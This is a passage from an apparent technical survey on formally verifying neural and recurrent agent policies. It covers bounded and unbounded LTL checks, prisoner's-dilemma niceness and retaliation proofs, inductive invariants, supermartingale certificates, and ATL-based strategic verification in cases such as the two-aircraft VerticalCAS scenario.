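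Simple Spread is the multi-agent test. Two or four agents move around a plane and try to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. Each agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks, and a network with two recurrent layers of 8 units chooses its moves. The agents may start anywhere in a square. The researchers checked two nested formulas about the first agent, for t up to 9:

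- F≤t G≤t (the agent is at a landmark): it reaches a landmark within t steps and then stays at a landmark for t steps.
- G≤t F≤t (the agent is at a landmark): at each of the next t steps, it is at most t steps away from its next visit to a landmark.

With t = 9, the nested formulas refer to states up to 18 steps ahead. Every instance needed the MILP, and the run time grew almost exponentially with t. The researchers report that the first formula holds and the second fails. These verdicts cannot both be right for the formulas as printed, because any path that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The run times are still a useful measure of how much computation the method needs. Both formulas describe only where one agent goes, not how the agents treat each other.

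### Counting histories in the prisoner's dilemma

In Lunar Lander and Simple Spread, wind or starting positions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many paths and a verifier cannot simulate them all. The prisoner's dilemma has finitely many paths over a fixed number of rounds. If two policies are deterministic and observe the moves exactly, playing them against each other produces only one path, so simulating the game once proves what happens in every round simulated.

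Checking niceness over T rounds also requires only one run, against an opponent that always cooperates, even if the actual opponent may do anything. This works for any architecture and takes T evaluations of the network. A run of 1,001 rounds would expose the drifting hidden unit.

Retaliation has to hold after every sequence of the opponent's moves, and the number of sequences doubles with each round. If the verifier saves the hidden state at every branching point instead of replaying each game from the start, checking all moves up to round T takes 2^T − 1 evaluations. That is about 1,000 for T = 10 and about a billion for T = 30. The number grows faster with more players, and with three opponents who each choose freely, ten rounds take about 150 million evaluations.

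For small networks, a billion evaluations is not many. One evaluation of Crayton's recurrent network takes about 1,200 multiplications. At a trillion multiplications per second, which a graphics processor can reach, running the network on every history takes about:

| Rounds | Time |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second |
| 40 | 22 minutes |
| 50 | 15 days |
| 60 | 43 years |

For up to about 40 rounds, an exact solver would struggle to beat exhaustive play. With ten opponent moves, the MILP for this network has ten integer variables for the moves and up to 320 for the ReLUs. The moves determine the values of all the ReLUs, so a solver that branches on the moves first has at most 1,024 cases to check, the same ones that exhaustive play runs through directly. The solver can do better only by ruling out many histories at once.

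The verifier can also merge histories that lead to exactly the same hidden state, continuing from only one of them, because the network will respond identically to whatever follows. A network compiled from a small state machine can keep returning to the same few hidden states, but a trained network may have slightly different hidden values after every history, in which case no histories merge.

### Treating many histories as one set

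Bound propagation can cover all histories in a single pass if it lets each of the opponent's moves take any value between 0 (cooperate) and 1 (defect). The work then grows in proportion to T instead of 2^T, but the bounds may become too loose to prove anything. The following small network plays grim trigger. Let u(t) be the opponent's move in round t and g the network's memory of past defections, which starts at 0:

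p(t) = ReLU(g(t−1) + u(t)), q(t) = ReLU(g(t−1) + u(t) − 1), g(t) = p(t) − q(t)

The agent defects in round t + 1 if g(t) > 0.5. The first defection raises g from 0 to 1, and g then stays at 1, so the agent always retaliates.

To prove retaliation after round t, the verifier sets u(t) = 1 and lets all earlier moves range from 0 to 1. Interval bounds give g = 1 after round 1, which proves that the agent retaliates in round 2. The true value of g is also 1 after rounds 2 and 3, but the bounds only place it between 0 and 2 after round 2 and between −2 and 3 after round 3. The bounds widen because interval arithmetic treats p and q as independent, although both depend on g(t−1) and u(t).

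This proof can be repaired by splitting cases or by linear relaxation. If the verifier treats u(1) = 0 and u(1) = 1 as separate cases, interval bounds give exactly g = 1 after round 2 in both, but splitting every move this way means checking all 2^T histories. Linear relaxation instead keeps track of how p and q are related. If g(t−1) is between 0 and 1, the upper line for q, (g(t−1) + u(t))/2, keeps g(t) from falling below 0, and the lower line, g(t−1) + u(t) − 1, keeps it from exceeding 1. The range therefore never widens. When u(t) = 1, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so g(t) = (g(t−1) + 1) − g(t−1) = 1. For this network, one pass with linear bounds proves retaliation after all of the roughly one billion 30-round histories. A network that has learned to retaliate may not have such a simple structure.

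Akintunde and colleagues found in two experiments that the precision lost by merging depends on the cases being merged. In the first, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid of ice and must avoid two holes. At each step it slides in the direction it chose or to either side, so ten steps produce 3^10 = 59,049 branches. Following the branches separately, the verifier proved in 111 seconds that the agent avoids the holes for ten steps. A single MILP that merged the branches took 58 minutes for eight steps and exceeded its one-hour limit at nine.

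The merged bounds were loose because the state has one entry per tile, equal to 1 if the agent is on that tile and 0 otherwise. If the agent moves down from the center, it can land on any of three tiles. Merging these outcomes allows all three entries to range from 0 to 1, so the bounds include a state in which the agent is on all three tiles at once.

Merging worked much better in the second experiment, which tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The three branches at each step were slightly different accelerations that the pilot might choose, and they led to similar altitudes. For one starting descent rate, the single MILP took half a second to prove that the aircraft was at a safe distance after ten steps, while following the branches separately took 170 seconds.

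In a repeated game, a retaliatory policy must respond differently to a cooperation and a defection in the latest round, so merging the two cases would remove information the proof needs. Twenty rounds later, the same two moves may have left almost identical hidden values. A verifier could therefore treat, say, the last three moves exactly and merge all earlier ones, which takes eight cases per round however long the game is. This works only if the network gradually forgets old moves. Grim trigger never forgets a defection, but its retaliation is still provable because it defects after any defection.

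### Noisy and spatial observations

Niceness needs only one run because an agent facing a constant cooperator always sees the same thing. If its observations are noisy, this is no longer true. Suppose the agent receives a reading of 0 when the opponent cooperates, and one hidden unit accumulates suspicion:

s(t) = ReLU(s(t−1) + reading − 0.1), starting from 0

The agent defects when s exceeds 0.5. With exact readings, s stays at 0 and the agent never defects first. If a cooperative move can instead produce any reading between 0 and 0.2, s can grow by 0.1 each round and reach 0.6 after six rounds. The agent would then defect in round 7 against an opponent who has only cooperated. Because there are infinitely many sequences of readings, a verifier needs bounds or a MILP even to check niceness. Bound propagation gives the exact maximum of s after t rounds, 0.1·t, but would still return "unknown"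 by itself. Running the network on readings that are all 0.2 gives a counterexample.

In a grid game, the agent sees positions instead of a list of moves, and the opponent can do many things without defecting. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game of Leibo and colleagues, a player has eight actions. If only firing the beam counts as a defection, the opponent has seven harmless actions per step, so there are about 280 million harmless sequences over ten steps from a single starting position. A nice agent must not fire first after any of them. Many of these sequences lead to the same positions, so if the agent has no memory, a verifier can merge them without approximation. A recurrent agent may have a different hidden state after each sequence, which would make checking its niceness as hard as checking retaliation.

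## Proving properties of games with no fixed end

A policy that never defects first must keep cooperating with a cooperator however long the game lasts, but a check over a fixed number of rounds covers only those rounds. The network with the drifting hidden unit passes a check of 1,000 rounds, and for any longer check, a network with a slower drift would pass. Game theory gives another reason to go beyond fixed-length checks. If both players know which round is the last, each gains by defecting in it, because nobody can punish them afterward. Once both expect that, nothing deters defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Reciprocity is advantageous in games whose end the players can't foresee, so a proof about it should hold for every length.

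### No algorithm decides every case

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* proves that verifying unbounded LTL formulas is undecidable for agents with memory, so no algorithm can return the right answer for every system and every formula. The proof relies on the ability of recurrent ReLU networks to carry out any computation. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) derive this result in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* from a 1995 construction by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag.

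No algorithm can decide niceness for all recurrent policies. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. For each machine, there is a recurrent ReLU network with two hidden units whose difference is 0 in every round if the machine never halts. If the machine halts after T steps, the difference is 1 in round T and 0 in all other rounds. Suppose this network plays the prisoner's dilemma, ignores the other player, and defects whenever the difference exceeds 0.5. It is nice exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that decided niceness for all recurrent policies would also decide which machines halt.

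The network has room for such computations because a single hidden value can store an unlimited amount of information. Chen and colleagues give a rule that writes a whole sequence of symbols into one number. For the opponent's moves, it becomes

h(t) = 3·h(t−1) + 1 after a cooperation, and 3·h(t−1) + 2 after a defection

The history C, D, D gives 1, then 5, then 17, and no other history gives 17.

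Chen and colleagues use the same construction to prove that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent networks always give the same output. Crayton's check compares a network with tit-for-tat on every sequence up to a stated length. No general algorithm can extend this comparison to all lengths, because one can build a network that plays tit-for-tat until a given machine halts and then deviates. No formula can calculate from a network's size how many rounds of testing are enough, since one could then run the network for that many rounds and learn whether the machine halts.

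Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide the property for every network, but it doesn't prevent a proof about a particular one. If a policy defects first, anyone who runs it will eventually see the defection. The difficulty is confirming that a violation will never occur.

### What finite precision changes

The construction needs hidden values of unlimited precision, which real hardware cannot provide. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216, so the code above is exact for 15 rounds and fails for some histories of 16. With 64-bit numbers, it is exact for 33 rounds.

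Finite precision makes the problem decidable in principle. If the game also has finitely many states, the graph search for finite-memory strategies applies, but even a 32-unit network can have far too many hidden states to search.

Rounding can also change whether a property holds. Suppose a hidden unit adds 1 in every round, and the policy defects once the unit exceeds 20 million. In exact arithmetic, this policy defects first. In 32-bit arithmetic, the unit stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number gives the same number after rounding, so the policy cooperates forever. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would therefore report a violation that never occurs in the deployed network. It can also miss a violation that occurs only because of rounding.

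### Loops and invariants

Two kinds of evidence can settle a question about all future rounds after a finite amount of work.

A *lasso* is a run that returns to an earlier state. The state includes the game's state and every agent's hidden values, so the rounds between the two visits can repeat forever, giving an infinite run. A solver can search for a lasso by encoding t rounds as MILP constraints and requiring the state after round t to equal an earlier state. If the opponent defects before the loop and the agent does not retaliate after that, including on the loop, the lasso disproves "eventually retaliates". No finite game can disprove this property.

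An *inductive invariant* is a set of states I that contains every starting state and that no allowed move can leave. If the property being verified holds for every state in I, it holds forever. Checking that no allowed move leaves I takes a single round of the closed-loop model described above, so an unbounded claim becomes a one-step problem for a network verifier.

| Question | Check over a fixed number of rounds | Lasso | Inductive invariant |
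|---|---|---|---|
| Is p always true? | can disprove | can disprove | can prove |
| Is p eventually true? | can prove, if every run reaches p in time | can disprove | can disprove, if p is false throughout the set |

Finding no lasso of up to t rounds doesn't prove the property, because a longer lasso may exist or a run may violate the property without ever repeating a state. Similarly, finding that a set isn't inductive doesn't disprove the property, because a different set might work.

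A well-chosen set can also prove a property when the bounds are too weak to. For the small network in the previous section whose output z stays at 0, linear bounds proved z ≤ 2 only up to step 4. The set of all z between 0 and 2 is an inductive invariant, because y1 − y2 is never positive and so z never rises. An exact check of one step therefore proves z ≤ 2 at every step. For the drifting unit, any inductive set that contains 0 must also contain 0.001, 0.002 and so on past 1, so no invariant can prove that the policy is nice.

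### A recurrent policy that is nice forever

Consider a policy with one hidden value, which receives a noisy reading x of the opponent's latest move:

h(t) = ReLU(0.5·h(t−1) + x(t)), h(0) = 0

The policy defects in round t + 1 if h(t) > 0.65 and cooperates otherwise. The reading lies between 0 and 0.2 after a cooperation and between 0.8 and 1 after a defection. Hidden values and readings are never negative, so the ReLU never changes its input.

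The interval [0, 0.4] is an invariant while the opponent cooperates. It contains the starting value of h, and if h is at most 0.4, the next value is at most 0.5·0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. The policy cooperates at every value in the interval, so it never defects first, which proves niceness.

Propagating bounds round by round doesn't find this interval. The upper bounds are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. They approach 0.4, but each is larger than the last, so no interval in the sequence contains the next one. The verifier has to guess a larger set. A natural first guess is the set on which the property holds, here [0, 0.65]. It works because the upper bound after one round is 0.5·0.65 + 0.2 = 0.525, which is below 0.65.

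The retaliation property holds for every history. After any defection, the reading is at least 0.8, so h is at least 0.8 regardless of its previous value, and the policy defects in the next round.

*Forgiveness.* Three cooperations in a row by the opponent always restore cooperation. The interval [0, 2] is an invariant whatever the opponent does, because 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. Starting from the worst value, 2, three cooperative readings of 0.2 give 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The policy then keeps cooperating unless the opponent defects again, because [0, 0.65] is an invariant under cooperation. If the policy has been cooperating for a long time, a single defection by the opponent leads to one or two rounds of punishment, depending on the noise.

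The proof of niceness depends on the range of readings. If cooperative readings can reach 0.35, the hidden value h can rise through 0.35, 0.525 and 0.6125 to 0.656, and the policy defects first after four cooperations. A check over three readings misses this violation. The critical value is 0.325, because a constant reading x drives h toward 2x. As the reading approaches 0.325 from above, the violation appears later, after four readings at 0.35, seven at 0.33, nine at 0.326 and twelve at 0.3251. No check over a fixed number of rounds would catch every violation, but testing whether [0, 0.65] is inductive gives the correct result at all these values. With readings of at most 0.2, h stays at or below 0.4, and the gap between 0.4 and 0.65 is far larger than any rounding error. Rounding errors can't accumulate because the network halves old errors in each round.

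### When two copies meet

These three proofs concern one policy against an arbitrary opponent. They don't show that two copies of the policy recover from a mistake. Suppose agent j defects by accident in round 1, and all readings are exactly 0 or 1.

| Round | h of agent i | Agent i | h of agent j | Agent j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 0 | D (mistake) |
| 2 | 1 | D | 0 | C |
| 3 | 0.5 | C | 1 | D |
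| 4 | 1.25 | D | 0.5 | C |
| 5 | 0.625 | C | 1.25 | D |
| 6 | 1.3125 | D | 0.625 | C |
| 7 | 0.656 | D | 1.3125 | D |

Two tit-for-tat players would alternate between cooperating and defecting until the next mistake. Here each punishment leaves a residue, and in round 7 agent i's value stays just above the threshold, so both agents defect from then on. The set of states in which both hidden values exceed 0.65 is inductive, because both agents defect there and their next values are at least 0.8. This invariant disproves the claim that the pair eventually cooperates again. It is consistent with the proof of forgiveness, since neither agent ever receives three cooperations in a row.

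A lasso also disproves it, but the run in the table isn't a lasso because, with readings of exactly 1, both values keep climbing toward 2 and never repeat. However, a solver can choose any readings in the allowed range. It can bring both values to 1.8 by round 10, and readings of 0.9 then keep them there.

A solver with a numerical tolerance treats nearly identical states as equal, so it can mistake a very slow change for a loop. For example, if the solver accepts differences of up to 10^−6 and an agent's grudge fades by 10^−7 per round, the solver would wrongly report that the agent never forgives.

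### Cart Pole and Pendulum

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* applies lasso search and invariant synthesis to two control tasks from Gymnasium, a standard library of reinforcement-learning environments. In Cart Pole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pendulum, a policy applies torque at a pivot to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. Both tasks suit unbounded questions because the pole or pendulum should stay up indefinitely once balanced.

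The results list run times with step numbers, such as 60 seconds at step 15. The researchers stopped each run after 10,000 seconds, and some runs reached that limit without a verdict. A timeout is a bigger loss here than in a bounded check, where a proof for nine steps remains valid even if the program runs out of time on ten. An unfinished search for an invariant proves nothing about future steps.

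According to *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, these experiments are the first to verify unbounded specifications, though Hosseini and Lomuscio's 2023 paper on a single recurrent agent already had "unbounded" in its title. Both tasks have only one player. Cart Pole requires keeping four physical quantities within bounds at once, in addition to the policy's hidden values, so a suitable invariant is much harder to guess than an interval for one number.

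### Learned certificates

When nobody can guess the invariant, a second neural network can learn it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general method. A *proof rule* lists conditions on a function of the system's state. If some function meets them, the property holds. A *certificate* is a function that meets the conditions. To find one, researchers train a network to meet the conditions on sampled states, then use a solver to check whether any state violates them. If one does, they add it to the training data and repeat. Errors in training cannot make the result unsound, because researchers accept a certificate only if the solver proves that no state violates the conditions.

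The worked policy has simple certificates that need no training. For niceness, take B(h) = 0.65 − h. B must be at least 0 at the start, the policy must cooperate wherever B ≥ 0, and no cooperative reading may take h from B ≥ 0 to B < 0. Engineers call such a function a *barrier certificate*, and the states where it is nonnegative form an inductive invariant.

To prove that an event eventually happens, one can find a *ranking function*, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount every round until the event occurs. For forgiveness, h itself is a ranking function, because it falls by at least 0.125 per round while it exceeds 0.65 and the opponent cooperates. Since h starts at no more than 2, it drops to 0.65 or below within 11 rounds. The true worst case is three rounds, so the bound of 11 is valid but loose.

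### Certificates for random systems

For a system with random steps, the certificate's condition on each step only has to hold on average. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses supermartingales to bound the probability of ever leaving a set I. The rule requires a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside I, and does not increase on average from any state inside I. The probability of ever leaving I is then at most the value of V at the starting state.

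Their running example is a random walk that goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49, and stays at 0 once it gets there. It can stand for a policy that keeps a trust score while it plays a constant cooperator through noisy observations, and that defects forever once the score reaches 0. Take V(x) = (49/51)^x. Its expected next value is

0.51·(49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49·(49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x

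so it doesn't change on average, and V(0) = 1. A policy that starts with a score of 10 therefore defects first with probability at most 0.67, and one that starts with 100 does so with probability at most 0.018. This covers all future rounds.

The paper also bounds this probability from below. Starting at 10, the walk reaches 50 before 0 with probability at most 0.38. A second function, 50 − x, falls by 0.02 per round on average, which rules out staying between 0 and 50 forever. The walk therefore reaches 0 with probability at least 0.62, and the true value is about 0.67. The method extends to every LTL property. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) addresses omega-regular properties, which include all LTL properties.

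Repeated retaliation can be expressed as the rule that if the opponent defects infinitely often, the agent retaliates infinitely often. The certificate must fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, in each round where the opponent defects and the agent does not. It may rise only in rounds where the agent defects. Since it can't fall below 0, the opponent can't keep defecting forever against an agent that has stopped retaliating.

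*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce such certificates as a by-product. The method gives a reward of 1 in each round in which the desired event occurs, or from which neither it nor its trigger can occur again. The value function, the expected discounted sum of future rewards, then rises on average as the event comes closer, so a constant minus the value function falls on average. The result requires a fixed limit on the expected waiting time. The paper tests it on a random grid world, solving for the value functions directly and confirming the probabilities with the PRISM model checker. Since that world has finitely many states, the experiments support the theorem but don't show whether a value function learned by a large network would yield a valid certificate.

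Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) prove that, conversely, if an LTL property holds with probability 1 in a system with countably infinitely many states, a certificate of their form exists. Earlier rules for such properties either could fail to prove some that hold or needed certificates that are hard to construct automatically. The result is consistent with undecidability, because a certificate can exist without any algorithm to find or check it. If an algorithm could list and check all the certificates, running it alongside a simulation that looks for a violation would decide the halting problem, since one of the two would always finish.

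Abate and Ichtchenko's paper and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* both work with a single random process, such as a robot on a grid or a gambler in a casino. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) moves the check to runtime, which can expose a faulty certificate but covers only the states the system visits.

### Certificates for several agents

Researchers have used learned certificates to verify that groups of agents stay safe and reach their goals, but not to verify reciprocity. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train controllers for four robots that must keep formation around obstacles, and for lines of vehicles that follow a leader. Each agent has its own barrier certificate for avoiding collisions and a second function that measures how far it is from its goal. The second function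 may rise temporarily if the agent's neighbors are still far from their goals, as long as the agents' combined influence on one another dies out. The verifier Marabou checks the conditions for each agent, and its counterexamples are used for further training.

Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three following vehicles and two hours for six, but timed out for 30 and 300. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle certificates for the longer lines without further computation, because each vehicle interacts only with its neighbors. As printed, the theorem they cite doesn't cover this reuse, because it requires a map that sends each agent of the new system to a different agent of the verified one, and 30 vehicles can't map to three in this way. A map that lets many vehicles share one verified counterpart might repair the argument, but someone would still have to show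 that the vehicles' influences on each other die out along the longer line. The guarantee also relies on a learned model of the physics. The researchers measured the model's largest error on a grid of sample points, and the error between those points could be larger.

In both of their tasks, all agents run verified controllers and share a goal, but a reciprocal agent can't assume either. A certificate for niceness or retaliation can still cover a single agent by treating the opponent's moves as a free input, as the proofs for the one-unit policy do. Nobody appears to have trained and verified such a certificate for a recurrent policy in a social dilemma. A claim about two particular agents, such as whether they return to cooperation after a mistake, needs a certificate over both agents' hidden states.

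## Checking what a group of agents can force

The proofs above establish how one policy behaves whatever the other agents do. It is also useful to know what the others can achieve against it, such as whether an exploiter can get ahead and stay ahead, or whether a player who defected by mistake can return to cooperation. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express these questions. Its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true if the agents in group A have strategies that make γ true whatever everyone else does.

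### Exploiters, mistakes and third parties

Suppose a fixed policy plays for i, and the state of the game includes j's lead, which is j's total payoff minus i's. The formula

⟨⟨j⟩⟩ F G (lead ≥ 10)

is true if j can reach a lead of 10 and never fall below it again. It is false against tit-for-tat, which never falls more than 5 points behind. With a threshold of 5 it would be true, because always-defect wins 5 points in round 1 and keeps them. Against win-stay-lose-shift, always-defect gains another 5 points every two rounds, so the formula is true for every threshold. To detect a lasting advantage, the threshold has to exceed what a policy can lose before it starts to punish.

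The formula ⟨⟨j⟩⟩ F G (c_i ∧ c_j), evaluated after j has defected, is true if j can restore lasting cooperation. This is weaker than forgiveness, which requires i to return to cooperation once j simply cooperates. For example, CAPRI, the three-round strategy that Murase and Baek picked out, never forgives a steady cooperator after exactly two defections, but j can restore cooperation by defecting twice more. Against grim trigger, j cannot restore cooperation.

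If i's policy is deterministic and j is the only other agent, j can plan every move in advance, so ⟨⟨j⟩⟩γ is true exactly when some course of play satisfies γ. The methods described earlier can search for such a course. If a third agent or chance can interfere, j may need a strategy that responds to what happens.

Take three players who can each put one point into a pot every round. The pot grows by some factor, and all three share it equally. If players 1 and 2 contribute and player 3 does not, a factor of 1.8 returns 1.2 points to each player, so the contributors gain 0.2. A factor of 1.2 returns only 0.8, so they lose 0.2. The formula

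⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G (c_1 ∧ c_2 ∧ neither 1 nor 2 loses points)

is therefore true for a factor of 1.8 and false for 1.2. Whether two particular policies keep cooperating is a separate question. If players 1 and 2 contribute only after rounds in which everyone else contributed, player 3 can end cooperation for good by withholding once. Both respond by withholding, and from then on each responds to the other. If they instead contribute whenever at least one other player did, they sustain each other whatever player 3 does, but they never punish player 3.

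### Agents that perceive with a network and act by a rule

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, developed the first method for checking strategic properties of systems with neural components. Each agent's local state consists of a private state, which can serve as memory, and a percept, which a ReLU network produces. A hand-written rule lists the actions the agent may take in each local state. At each step, all agents simultaneously choose permitted actions, which change the private states and the environment, and each network then computes a new percept from the new situation. A self-driving car has this design if a network interprets the camera images and a conventional program decides how to steer.

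The properties come from a bounded fragment of ATL\*. Its main operator, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ X^k φ, means that group Γ can make φ true after k steps. A companion operator means that Γ cannot prevent φ from being true after k steps. The fragment fixes k in advance because verification is undecidable for formulas without a time limit.

### What a strategy may depend on

A strategy in this framework maps an agent's current local state to a set of actions and has no other memory. This restriction matters for reciprocity because punishment responds to past actions. One bit in the private state is enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and the model allows it because private states can depend on every agent's latest actions. Without that bit, an agent may be in the same local state after a defection as after cooperation, and a rule that assigns one action to each local state then cannot punish the defection.

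The check is more permissive than the restriction to local states suggests. A strategy returns a set of actions, and the definition of "can force" lets the group choose from that set separately in each global state. Suppose agent i's local state records nothing, and the property is that i's move in round 2 equals j's move in round 1. No single action guarantees this, because j could have played the other one. But the strategy "cooperate or defect" passes the check, because the definition lets i defect in the global state where j defected and cooperate in the one where j cooperated, even though i cannot tell these states apart.

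The check may therefore find that a group can force an outcome by using information that its members lack. If it finds that an exploiter cannot force an advantage, that result is still valid, because the exploiter had more power in the check than it really has.

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an ATL formula holds when agents see only part of the system's state but remember everything they have seen. In the proof, two agents with different but overlapping views must coordinate. The overlap transfers enough information between courses of play to simulate a Turing machine. Verification tools therefore restrict what agents remember or assume that they see everything.

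### Turning strategies into constraints

Akintunde and colleagues translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). To encode ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ X φ, the program has a 0-or-1 variable for each joint action of the group, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1. It has a separate copy of the next state for each possible reply by the other agents, and φ must be true in every copy. For longer horizons, the program repeats this construction from each copy. The verifier encodes the negation of the property and searches a given set of starting states for one that satisfies the negation. If none exists, the property holds for every starting state in the set, which may be infinite.

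With two agents that have two actions each, checking whether one agent can force an outcome takes two copies of the next state, four of the state after that, and so on, for a total of 62 copies over five steps. Each copy requires a new evaluation of both agents' networks.

The researchers also tried splitting the problem into many smaller programs, one for each combination of choices. The verifier can solve these in parallel and stop at the first one that yields a violation. But the number of combinations grows even faster than the number of copies. For the same question, their construction gives 4 programs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and about a billion for four.

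The problem is PSPACE-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Those problems include finding the winner of many two-player games with a limited number of moves. The problem is also in coNEXPTIME, which means that a correctly guessed violation can be confirmed in exponential time. This upper bound follows from the size of the MILP, which can grow exponentially with both the number of steps and the number of agents. Whether the problem is in PSPACE is an open question.

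### Two aircraft

The experiment uses VerticalCAS, a prototype system that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The original scenario had one advised aircraft and an intruder in level flight. Akintunde and colleagues gave each aircraft its own system. Each system has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory. A network has four inputs (the relative altitude, the two climb rates, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation), seven hidden layers of 45 units, and nine outputs that score advisories such as "do not climb". A pilot whose climb rate already complies does not accelerate; otherwise, the pilot chooses between two accelerations that fit the advisory.

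At the start, one aircraft ("own") descends at 5 feet per second, the other ("int", for intruder) climbs at the same rate, and 25 seconds remain until they lose horizontal separation. They are safe when their altitudes differ by more than 100 feet. The researchers checked two properties:

- ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ X^k safe: the first pilot can ensure that the aircraft are safe after k seconds.
- ¬⟨⟨int⟩⟩ X^k ¬safe: the intruder's pilot cannot ensure that they are unsafe after k seconds.

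If the first pilot can ensure safety, the intruder cannot prevent it. But the intruder may be unable to prevent safety even when the first pilot cannot ensure it, because the pilots act at the same time. The first pilot may have a safe move against each of the intruder's moves but no single move that is safe against all of them. The same happens in a round of the prisoner's dilemma, where j cannot prevent the two from making the same move, yet i cannot ensure it.

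The table shows how many seconds the single MILP took to decide the first pilot's property. The gap is the intruder's altitude minus the first aircraft's, plus or minus 2 feet.

| k | Gap −30 ft | Gap 10 ft | Gap 50 ft | Gap 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 9.6 | 9.2 |

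These times include both proofs and refutations. At k = 1 the property fails for every gap, because the altitude difference changes by only about 10 feet in the first second.

With a gap of −30 feet and k = 3, solving many small programs one after another took 59 seconds, compared with 303 for a single MILP. With the other three gaps, the small programs ran out of time at k = 3, and they never finished for k = 4. The paper reports that they were also more efficient for a gap of 10 feet, but for the first pilot's property at k = 3, only the single MILP finished.

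Even the easiest cases cover only five of the 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Each formula also concerns a single moment, so proving that the pilot can reach safety at second 5 doesn't prove that the pilot can stay safe afterward. And a proof that the pilot can ensure safety doesn't show that the pilot will make the right choices.

### Equilibria when perception is neural

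The formula ⟨⟨own⟩⟩ X^k safe treats the intruder as an adversary, although both pilots want to avoid a collision. Similarly, the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually wants a high payoff for itself rather than harm to its partner. Game theorists describe such cases with equilibria. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if this remains true after every possible history, including those in which a player has deviated.

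*Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) computes subgame-perfect equilibria for agents that perceive through neural networks. The agents act simultaneously in a continuous environment, and their private states can change at random. A network classifies the situation into one of finitely many percepts, which determines the available actions. The method lists every history that can follow from one starting state within a fixed number of steps. This lets it run the networks on each state reached instead of encoding them as constraints, so it works with any type of network. But the result covers only that starting state, whereas the MILP of Akintunde and colleagues covers a whole set of them.

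The main case study extends the two-aircraft scenario by giving each pilot a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which tends to rise after the pilot follows an advisory and fall otherwise. When both pilots aim to increase the altitude difference, the equilibrium strategies bring them to safety in fewer steps than the strategies computed against an adversary. A second version also rewards trust and low fuel consumption, with a safety limit of 200 feet. Over two or three seconds, the pilots always follow the advisories. Over four seconds, they ignore 20% to 25% of them, and the altitude difference reaches 199 feet. The largest model, covering four seconds of flight, had 36,639 states. It took 25 minutes to build, and computing a Nash equilibrium took another 27 seconds.

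*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) covers games with an unlimited number of rounds in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Later rewards are discounted, so the distant future has little effect and the game can be solved approximately. The algorithm divides the continuous states into finitely many regions and stores one value for each. To check whether j can exploit i, one can reward j with its payoff minus i's. If both players choose freely in the prisoner's dilemma, the value of this game is 0, since either can avoid falling behind by always defecting, so the result is informative only when i's trained policy is fixed.

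Both papers assume that agents know the full state when they choose. In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption for one of two agents, which sees only the output of its network while the other sees everything. They test the method on a pedestrian who crosses in front of a vehicle and on a pursuit game.

In all these frameworks, the network handles perception and a hand-written rule limits which actions the agent can choose. The verifier considers different strategies for choosing among those actions. A policy trained end to end leaves nothing to choose, because the network itself picks the action. One can still include such a policy by making it part of the environment, whose state consists of real numbers and can hold the policy's hidden values. The verifier then finds what the *other* agents can achieve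 against it. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* covers recurrent networks that choose the actions themselves, but its formulas cannot express what a group could do with a different strategy.

### Testing "both reciprocate" as an equilibrium

To test whether two trained policies form a Nash equilibrium, one can fix agent j's policy, compute the most that any strategy could earn against it, and compare this with what agent i's policy earns, then repeat the test with the roles reversed. For two deterministic policies and ten rounds, each test requires checking 1,024 sequences of moves.

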